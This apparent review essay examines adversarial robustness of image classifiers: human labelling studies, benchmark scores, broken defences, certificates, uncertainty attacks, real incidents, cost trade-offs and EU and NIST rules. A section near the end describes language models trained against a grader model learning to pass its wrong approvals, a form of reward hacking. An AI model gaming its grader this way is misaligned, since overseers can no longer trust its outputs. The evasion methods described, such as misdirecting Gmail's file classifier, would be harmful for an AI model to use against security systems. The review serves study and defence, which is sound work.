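Attacks can unintentionally change what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The network labelled 73.71% of the altered pictures correctly. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 that it got wrong.

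The three participants' average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have correctly labelled every picture that had not fooled the network. That implies they correctly labelled about 64% of the pictures that had. They did 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions of those pictures, so the attack caused most of their mistakes.

The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because they no longer visibly showed the labelled object. They judged this from the three people's answers and confidence, and from the answers of the language model GPT-4. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. Some of these pictures clearly show an object of a different class, so it is doubtful that people made an error in labelling them.

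Invalid pictures make the network's score too low, but they don't explain why people did better. Without them, the network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The comparison still favours people, because the attack was aimed at the network. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that the figures don't measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them.

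People fail a standard that allows changes as large as those Gaziv and colleagues used, but nobody has shown that people fail one limited to changes as small as the one made to the panda image. So someone who demands only that a classifier resist very small changes is not clearly asking for more than people achieve. However, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) caution in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that individual people may have their own weak points, which stay hidden because experimenters cannot attack one person's visual system directly.

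### Do robust networks draw the line where people do?

Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made a chosen pair of the networks disagree. One might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels with no time limit, and also said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures for which it was one of the pair. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

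The networks' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem. On each picture, exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given person, so the pair must average 50%. A network with human-like categories could still have outscored the others, and in simulations such a network scored above 85%, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest.

Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a better comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not reliably agree with people more often.

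These pictures are evidence that a classifier can be robust without being right for the reasons a human would be. Adversarial training makes a network's labels stable near ordinary photographs, but it doesn't determine where the network draws its boundaries elsewhere. The pictures don't measure how easily small changes mislead people, because they are not small alterations of photographs.

### Looking again, checking and declining to answer

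Most of these experiments made people choose a label, even if none seemed right to them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with ten labels and a "Cannot tell" button, because without the button a lucky guess looks the same as recognition. The option also matters outside the laboratory, since a radiologist who cannot read a scan can say so.

Declining to answer helps only if people can tell when they are likely to be wrong, and to some extent they can. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, participants agreed with the majority of the others about 93% of the time when they were certain, compared with about 86% overall. The people who labelled attacked photographs for Bartoldson and colleagues were also usually right when they were confident. A "Cannot tell" button would therefore prevent many mistakes on unclear pictures, but it would help much less with pictures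 that clearly show the wrong thing, because people would see no reason to doubt them.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) is about digits that different people read differently. The researchers generated about 20,000 digits near the boundaries between networks' labels, asked 400 people what number each one showed, and kept the answers of the 246 who passed the attention checks. A second person's answer can reveal that such a digit is ambiguous even when the first person had no doubt. It is less useful when an attack misleads most people in the same way.

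Looking longer has a similar limit. It can correct a mistake made at a glance, but if a photograph of a dog has been altered until it plainly shows a bird, more time won't help the viewer recognise the dog. Evidence from another source might help. Suppose altered X-rays mislead a doctor 60% of the time, and a laboratory test that the forger cannot alter exposes 90% of those mistakes. The forger then succeeds only 6% of the time, although the doctor's first impression is still wrong just as often.

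Against a forger, checks like this probably matter more than a stable first impression. A hospital could use the same laboratory test to check a network's label, so such checks aren't a special advantage of human judgement. But people often have some idea of when a check is needed. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was very confident about the digits it misread, so nobody could have used its confidence to decide which labels to check.

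## What attack tests and certificates show about a single output

Suppose a doctor has one X-ray that a classifier has labelled "no Covid". She could ask a colleague to attack the X-ray and see whether the label changes, rather than rely on the classifier's confidence. She could also ask for a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size would alter the label.

If the attack succeeds, the doctor knows that a small change can flip the label. If it fails, she knows only that this attack didn't find such a change. The same is true of a whole test set. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the budget, but a tester can try only some of the possible changes, so

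robust accuracy ≤ share of inputs still labelled correctly after the attack

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a demonstration with 50 photographs. The network labelled 46 of them correctly before any attack. A standard attack left 29 correct labels, and a stronger pair of attacks left 26. At least three photographs therefore kept their correct labels under the first attack but lost them under the stronger pair. Running only the first attack on one of those photographs would have given no sign that its label could be changed, and a better attack might change some of the remaining 26.

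### Defences that passed their tests

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Take the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and suppose its developer adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then gives no direction for the attack and fails on every image. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when choosing a direction and raise every input by 0.1. Each rounded value also rises by 0.1, and the score rises by 1.0, just as it did without the rounding.

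Many published defences had this weakness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of their methods replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Researchers then began to design attacks for their own defences, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry got around thirteen defences whose developers had already tried such attacks. The result shows that a developer's own test can be badly wrong, but not that every defence fails, because they chose the thirteen for their teaching value.

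RobustBench tries to avoid the problem by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not solve a new optimisation problem for each input. It tests them with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

Even so, the standard test has recently given a misleading result. MeanSparse, a defence from 2024, adds a step that blocks small variations in the internal values of an adversarially trained network. According to RobustBench, one such network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have been a record. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the blocking step lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network MeanSparse was supposed to improve. MeanSparse also came first under AutoAttack on RobustBench's three other lists of this kind, but on each, the best available estimate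 of its robustness is now lower than an older network's.

### The best scores and what they mean for one label

The table gives the highest robust accuracies in RobustBench's list, which its maintainers last updated in March 2025. The CIFAR-10 record for per-pixel changes was still the same in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench was still from 2024.

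| Image set | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Year of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 overall | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

In the first row, the network mislabels 632 of every 10,000 photographs, and an attacker can make it mislabel at least another 1,997. So when the network labels a random test photograph correctly, there is at least a 21% chance that an attacker could have changed the label by altering the photograph, although some of the altered photographs no longer clearly match their original label. On CIFAR-100 the chance is at least 43%. These averages don't identify which labels an attacker could change.

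If nobody has altered the doctor's X-ray, a robust classifier may be less likely than an ordinary one to label it correctly. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same designs and found that the robust ones were 8.52 percentage points less accurate on average. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match, the average drop in accuracy under the per-pixel budget was 7.92 points.

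Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attackers alter inputs. In RobustBench's list, an ordinary network of the ResNet-50 design labels 76.52% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but none under attack. The most robust ResNet-50 scores 64.02% and 34.96%. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, the two are equally accurate in use when

76.52(1 − q) = 64.02(1 − q) + 34.96q

This gives q ≈ 0.26, so the robust network is better only if attackers alter more than about a quarter of the photographs. After ordinary training, one CIFAR-10 design scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% on attacked ones, while its most robust version scores 92.16% and 67.73%. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 3.7% for this design. Both thresholds would be higher if better attacks lowered the robust accuracies.

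### A proof from noisy copies

A certificate avoids the weakness of attack tests because it covers every change within the budget, including changes nobody has thought of. One way to get a certificate for a large network is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network label them all, and returns the most common label.

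The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. No change to the image with an overall size below R can alter the result of the vote, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Overall size again means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, and 1% lies below −2.326. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then

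R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because changing the image by an amount r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst possible arrangement of labels, the winner's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

where Φ converts a position back into a share. A change of 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation, so at least 91% of the copies still vote for the winner. At 1.16, the winner's share could be as low as 50% and the runner-up's as high as 50%, so the guarantee ends.

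The software has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose it labels 1,000 copies, all as "panda". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If it labels 100,000 copies, again all as "panda", the radius rises to only about 1.91.

The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the network's answer to the original image. GoogLeNet's answer could still be fragile even if the vote among its answers to noisy copies of the panda image were stable. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details the network needs. Cohen and colleagues reported that their method gave a correct label with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a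 diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying each copy.

### Checking every case

Exact verification analyzes the network's arithmetic and doesn't rely on random samples. Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is linear as long as it stays on or stays off, so a program can split the possible inputs into cases according to which units are on, then find the highest score in each case.

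Consider a network with one input x, two such units and the score

max(0, x − 0.25) + max(0, 0.35 − x) − 0.2

It answers "dark" if the score is below zero. At x = 0.3 the score is −0.1. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can choose any x from 0.2 to 0.4, which creates three cases:

- From 0.2 to 0.25, only the second unit is on, and the highest score is −0.05.
- From 0.25 to 0.35, both units are on, and the score is always −0.1.
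- From 0.35 to 0.4, only the first unit is on, and the highest score is −0.05.

The score never reaches zero, so "dark" has a certificate.

A quicker method bounds each unit separately. Each can output up to 0.15, so the score can't exceed 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.1. This bound doesn't rule out a flip, even though the three cases show that a flip is impossible. It is too loose because it assumes both units can reach 0.15 at once, and no single x makes them do so.

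The number of cases can double with each undecided unit. Fifty such units could create about 10¹⁵ cases, which would take 36 years to check at a million a second. Good programs save time by using quick bounds where they can and splitting only the remaining cases, but they may still run out of time, as Izza and Marques-Silva's solver did in two of eleven tests. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition therefore sets time limits. Randomised smoothing scales more easily because it needs only the network's labels.

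A missing certificate is not evidence that a label is wrong. The program may have run out of time, or the input may lie near a boundary where a correct classifier has to change its answer. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes points spread over a high-dimensional sphere, where a point's correct label depends on which side of the equator it is on. Most of the points are close to the equator, so even a classifier that is always right has only a small margin around most of them.

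### A stable label can be wrong

A certificate proves that a label won't change within the budget, but not that the label is true. A program that labels every patient "healthy" has a valid certificate for every patient at every budget, including the sick ones. A detector that relies only on the hospital's marker can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show that a label is right in the causal sense. Some images of digits had even been altered so that most people saw a different digit, though the classifier's label was provably stable.

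Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier's label is both correct and certified. They can calculate it because they know the true labels, but the doctor does not know the true label of her X-ray. A certificate still helps her if the classifier's correct labels are more likely to be certified than its wrong ones.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 X-rays, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. If 560 of the correct labels and 40 of the wrong ones have certificates, a certified label is right 93% of the time. If 140 of the wrong ones have certificates instead, that figure falls to 80%, the same as the classifier's overall accuracy. The certificates are mathematically sound in both cases. To know which case she is in, the doctor needs a record of how often certified labels have been right, so even with a proof of stability she still has to ask the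 reliabilist's question about past performance.

### The wrong distance or too small a budget

A radius of 1.16 can't be compared directly with the panda's 0.007, because the radius measures the overall size of a change and 0.007 is the change to each pixel value. Changing all 150,528 pixel values in a GoogLeNet image by 0.007 gives an overall size of 0.007 × √150,528, or about 2.7, which is more than twice the radius. A certificate with this radius would therefore not rule out the panda attack. If every pixel value changed by the same amount, it would cover changes only up to about 0.003.

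Swapping the marker on an X-ray is a change even farther outside the radius. If the swap turned a 20-by-20-pixel square from black to white, the overall size of the change would be √400 = 20.

The same limit applies to attack tests. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of them, while three adversarially trained ones correctly labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example, because Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across a wider range of common distortions. But a user whose camera faces a foggy road would care more about fog than about the average.

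Testing with several distances can reduce this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing ten RobustBench networks under three distances exposed failures that a single distance hides. Even several distances can't cover every change that someone might make. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how a system will perform against real attackers.

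### An image altered before it arrived

A certificate shows that every image near the one the classifier received gets the same label, but not whether the received image had already been altered. If someone altered a panda picture before sending it, the software may certify "gibbon", because every image near the altered one also gets that label.

A certificate does show that an alteration smaller than the certified radius didn't change the label. Suppose the doctor receives an X-ray with a certified radius of 1.16, and an attacker has changed it by at most 1. The original X-ray lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The doctor doesn't need to know whether the attack took place, because it can't have affected the answer. The label may still be wrong, but only if the classifier would also have been wrong about the original.

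This reasoning fails once the alteration is larger than the radius. An attacker who moves an image by 3 can take it well past the boundary, into a region where the wrong label has a large radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein produced such images in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). Their changes were large in total but smooth, like a faint shadow over the picture, so people hardly noticed them. The wrong labels had large certified radii, which would have misled a user who took a large radius as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image.

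### Declining to answer

Rather than accept every label, a hospital can send doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. The simplest method is to set a threshold for the classifier's confidence. Another common measure of doubt is entropy, calculated from the probabilities p that the classifier gives to the labels:

H = −Σ p log p

With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Confidence and entropy are useful on ordinary images if the classifier's errors tend to have low confidence or high entropy, but an attacker can change both measures along with the label.

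*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises a classifier's confidence in wrong labels and lowers its confidence in correct ones, without changing any label. For example, if radiologists review only X-rays classified with confidence below 0.9, the attack might raise a wrong "no Covid" from 0.6 to 0.95, so that no radiologist sees the X-ray, and lower a correct "no Covid" from 0.95 to 0.6. This attack wouldn't affect robust accuracy, which depends only on the labels.

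Ledda and colleagues use attacks to search for the lowest and highest entropy possible for each image within the budget. They argue, from theory and from tests on RobustBench networks, that adversarial training narrows this range, so a defence against wrong labels also makes entropy harder to manipulate. That seems plausible, since a network that changes its label less easily will often change its probabilities less easily too. But attacks can miss the extremes, so the true range may be wider than the one they found. Adversarial training also makes a network underconfident on ordinary images, which could send more of them to the radiologist.

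A narrow range doesn't make the measure of doubt accurate, either. Ledda and colleagues distinguish doubt about an ambiguous input, such as a character that could be a 5 or an S, from doubt due to ignorance, such as not knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous. Entropy mainly measures doubt about ambiguous inputs. Augustin's adversarially trained network was fairly confident about images that belonged to none of its classes, and it could have stayed fairly confident under every small change to them.

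The hospital could instead accept a label only if its certified radius is at least 1. An attacker limited to changes smaller than 1 then can't get a new wrong label accepted. A confidence threshold alone doesn't guarantee this. But the rule still accepts mistakes that the classifier makes confidently and stably on unaltered X-rays, and it rejects correct labels with small margins. A confidence threshold may be better at catching ordinary mistakes, so a hospital could reasonably require both high confidence and a large enough radius.

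Either rule also lets an attacker cause delay. If a hospital normally sends 50 of its 1,000 daily X-rays to a radiologist, an attacker who pushes another 200 below the threshold gives the radiologist five times the usual work. The hospital could lower the threshold to cope, but it would also accept more of the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

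## Classifiers in use: real attackers, other protections and legal duties

Flooding a radiologist with doubtful X-rays requires a motive and a way to alter the files, and most outsiders have neither. A threat model sets out these facts for one particular use of a classifier, along with what happens after a wrong label. Someone could fool almost any classifier, and a threat model makes that claim specific enough to check. A patient who wants sick leave might benefit from a false "Covid" label but can't access the scanner's files. A technician can access them but could more easily change the patient's record.

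### What real attackers have to preserve

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see. They sorted attackers by what the altered input must still do.

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
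| Keep the content of a given input | Stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Submit something that looks genuine | Get a banned person past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Submit something with a certain content | Send spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Submit anything at all | Unlock a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped. A spammer often writes a message from scratch, so it has no original to resemble. Some attackers would prefer a subtle change because it might go unnoticed for longer, but if it fails they can try a larger one.

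Researchers often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign altered to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could simply knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. They also consider a driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. Anyone who received the fine by mistake could challenge it, and a person would then look at the photograph. Covering the plate with mud would work better for the driver, because neither a camera nor a person could read it.

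An attacker may succeed without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. If a network mislabels 5% of images, someone who tries 20 has about a 64% chance of finding an error. If adversarial training raises the error rate to 8%, the chance rises to about 81%. A defence against small changes can therefore help an attacker who has many inputs to choose from and doesn't care which one works.

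Gilmer and colleagues also tested a digit-recognition network that resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed the images in two ways that left the digits readable to people. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how to weigh such errors. He argued that the number of inputs a classifier gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can easily find the errors, repeat them and use them against other classifiers. He also thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In a comparison reprinted in the paper, one defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were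 present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended network was never the best choice, however common attacks were.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) that people don't decide whether a file is malicious by looking at it. If an attacker changes 1,000 bytes and the file still does harm, it is still malware.

But resistance to small changes can still help against attackers who can make large ones, because they could also use any small change that fools the classifier. By Gilmer and colleagues' argument, though, blocking small changes may achieve little while easier attacks remain possible.

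### What robustness costs, and what else a defender can do

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) consider the same question from the defender's side. They argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, and support this with a simple calculation.

Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 95% of unaltered inputs and wrong on every altered one, and attackers alter 1% of inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it mislabels 495 of the 9,900 unaltered ones and all 100 altered ones, which makes 595 errors. The calculation treats a robust classifier as equally accurate on both kinds of input, so it makes fewer errors only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. In general, the most accuracy that a robust classifier can afford to lose is

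z = A × p

where A is the ordinary classifier's accuracy and p is the share of altered inputs. The assumption of equal accuracy is generous to robust classifiers, since the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is about 20 percentage points less accurate under attack.

The formula also assumes that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. A borrower who got a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error on an altered input costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

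z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

| Cost of an error on an altered input | Accuracy that the robust classifier needs |
|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 94.05% |
| 10 times an ordinary error | 86.3% |
| 100 times an ordinary error | 47.3% |

The advice not to build a robust model therefore depends heavily on what attacks cost. In the last row, a robust classifier would be worth having even if it were wrong more than half the time. A company in that position should probably ask whether to rely on a classifier at all.

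However, a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train, according to Raff and colleagues. Suppose this adds $100,000 to the cost of training, spread over a million labels, and the robust classifier is 94.5% accurate. It then prevents 4.5 errors per 1,000 labels for an extra $100. If all errors cost the same, each must cost more than about $22 for the robust classifier to pay for itself.

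Companies can also reduce the risk by requiring customers to register before submitting anything, adding rules that don't depend on the model, or retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working. They can check a random sample of labels by hand to help estimate p. If 300 random checks find no successful attack, the company can be 95% confident that such attacks affect less than about 1% of inputs. That bound doesn't cover next month's inputs, though, and even 1% may be too much if each attack causes a very large loss.

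Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as if they were live, and obtained $77 million in those people's names. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, in-person registration, with each person receiving a cryptographic key that proves their identity. If registration cost $50 a person, $77 million would pay for more than 1.5 million registrations.

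Robustness to small changes would not have prevented this fraud. The deepfakes were meant to look like the people whose identities the attackers had stolen, so a system that recognised those faces perfectly might still have accepted the videos without detecting that someone else was sending them. A key is a more direct way to check who the sender is.

### Where the argument stops

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in some cases. The antivirus company Cylance sold a malware detector that anyone could install and take apart. Outsiders worked out what the detector associated with trusted software and added it to malicious files so that the detector would pass them. Cylance couldn't keep its product away from attackers, and its response reportedly included making the model more robust. Raff and colleagues also single out banks, governments and companies whose models many other businesses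 use, because a successful attack on them is worth so much.

They rate attacks by someone with full knowledge of a model as generally impractical, with a probability close to zero. Nasr and colleagues describe an important exception in Gmail, which used a classifier called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and choose a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same internal values that Gmail used, so anyone could study it. The researchers could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. The file then went to the wrong scanner, which was less likely to recognise the malware.

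For someone who already had malware, this was easier than the usual approach of disguising what the file does. The attack also shows that adding more checks doesn't always add protection. If three independent checks each catch 90% of malicious files, only 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the first check determines which of the others run, an attacker who fools it may avoid the check that would have caught the file.

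The researchers helped Google build a stronger version, which is now in use. Even a well-equipped attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think resisting every attack is the wrong goal. They want to make attacks difficult enough that the classifier is no longer the weakest part of the system.

Raff and colleagues expect the same change of priorities elsewhere, because fooling the model will eventually become the easiest attack left as companies improve their ordinary security. They say research on attacks is also valuable for a separate reason, which is that it helps explain what models learn and why. Their cost calculation can't explain this, since a company could reasonably decide that a robust model isn't worth the money and still not know whether its classifier uses the right features.

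### Incidents and demonstrations

Reports of attacks often mix incidents, in which someone wanted to benefit or do harm, with demonstrations by researchers who wanted to show what was possible.

| Classifier | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Senders misspelled telltale words or put their text in images | Incidents |
| Video copyright detectors | Pirates cropped films or re-filmed a screen | Incidents |
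| Tax office's face recognition | Fraudsters used deepfakes and stolen photographs | Incident |
| Cylance's malware detector | Outsiders made malicious files resemble trusted ones, and the company learned of it | Demonstration |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to design messages that passed | Demonstration |
| Gmail's file classifier | Researchers misdirected files, with Google's permission | Demonstration |

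The incidents are evidence that people attack classifiers, but none required a change too small to see. The carefully computed changes come from the demonstrations, some of which also exaggerate the danger. The messages in the Proofpoint case got past one part of the company's system, but according to Raff and colleagues the other parts still worked.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the researchers' sense or by attackers using gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the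 rest, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

They also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 attempts. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, so an experienced attacker may see no reason to learn about gradients.

This evidence has large gaps, and Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing study covered pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page the detector confidently labelled harmless. A successful attack may leave no trace, and a company that discovers one may prefer not to publish it. Good overall accuracy can also hide attacks, as it did for the file filter.

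Later papers often repeat their finding without adding to it. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited it as the reason to think nobody uses gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions. Nasr and colleagues say, slightly more cautiously, that there are very few known cases of harm from such attacks.

The people who run these systems give a somewhat different picture. Interviews in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) revealed partly automated fraud against classifiers in use. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used a survey to estimate how many incidents never reach the media, and concluded that attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites work suggesting that these attacks happen much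 more often than many practitioners realise. The last two claims are compatible, since attacks could be fairly rare and still more common than practitioners think. But many practitioners know little about such attacks, so they may not recognise the ones they experience.

The lack of known incidents may be partly due to other protections. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. Attackers can't easily learn by trial and error because the first layers block mass attempts, and the result depends on several layers and doesn't appear immediately. If protections like these explain the lack of known incidents, a company that copies the classifier without them can't expect the same record.

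The evidence supports Vandenburgh's view that attacks are remote in some settings and his concession that they are always nearby in others, such as social media. It only weakly supports the conclusion that computed attacks are remote wherever nobody has reported one.

### Errors that nobody intends

A classifier can also face inputs selected for its errors even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose an engineer uses software to generate thousands of bridge designs and keeps those that a classifier labels "safe". These will include any dangerous designs that the classifier mislabels, and the longer the software searches, the more of them it can find. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial robustness with Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target.

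Developers of language models can create the same situation when they train one model to write answers that another model grades highly. A grader that labels each answer "correct" or "incorrect" is a classifier, and the training searches for any answer the grader will label "correct".

Suppose a grader approves every correct answer and wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 incorrect ones. On an easy task, where half the answers are correct, about 0.1% of the approved answers are wrong. On a hard task, perhaps only 1 in 10,000 answers is correct. Out of a million answers, the grader then approves 100 correct ones and about 1,000 incorrect ones, so about 91% of the approved answers are wrong. The grader still judges about 99.9% of all the answers on the hard task correctly, but that accuracy is of little use to someone who sees only the approved ones.

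Training can make this worse if the wrong answers that pass share a feature, such as a confident tone. Rewarding those answers will make the feature more common, and the grader's error rate will rise above 1 in 1,000. Developers therefore need to measure a grader's errors on answers from models trained against it, because it may make far fewer errors on ordinary answers. The figures in this example are invented.

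A classifier's errors can be too rare for any practical random test to find and still be easy to find by searching. In an earlier experiment that Gilmer and colleagues describe, researchers trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. Even when a network's error rate on random points was below 1 in 100 million, an attacker could reliably find points that it got wrong. This artificial task has many dimensions and a very simple rule, so the result doesn't tell us how language models behave as graders.

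This is a serious problem for the argument that unlikely errors don't matter. Vandenburgh can excuse a fragile classifier if few people have the motive and means to attack it. But when the goal is to find inputs the classifier accepts, the search makes errors likely even if nobody is attacking it. A reliabilist would have to judge the classifier by its success rate on the inputs the search selects.

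It is less clear that adversarial training would help. It relies on labelled examples, but a newly written answer or bridge design has no original to supply the correct label, and the search can move far from anything in the training data. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks often made people see the new label too, so optimising against such a network may produce more of what people wanted. But Augustin's adversarially trained network was fairly confident about images that belonged to none of its classes, and a search could end up with images like those.

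Developers can also stop the search earlier, or check the results with a method that wasn't used in training. For example, if the result is a computer program, they can run it to see if it works rather than ask a grader whether it looks correct. As with the tax office's cryptographic keys, a separate check may help more than a better classifier.

### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. "Robustness" here mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance by having a backup.

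The Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. The same duty covers tampering with training data and attacks on confidential information. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. A provider that kept outsiders away from the inputs and had a person review suspicious ones might therefore comply without adversarial training, depending on how regulators interpret "appropriate".

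These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. An ordinary spam filter is in neither group, so Article 15 won't cover some of the classifiers that people attack most often.

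The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks and defences. The attacks include evasion, the usual security term for attacks with adversarial examples. NIST intends the report to give other standards and future guides a common language, not to set a score that a classifier must reach.

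In a presentation, Vassilev listed security and resilience among the attributes of trustworthy AI, along with safety, privacy, fairness and explainability. He said that an organisation can't maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness, and has to set priorities according to the system and its use. He said the same of explainability and adversarial robustness, though adversarial training can make a network's gradients easier to interpret.

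So Article 15 and NIST both treat resistance to small changes as one measure among several. Neither makes it a general condition of trust or a test of whether a classifier is right for the right reason.
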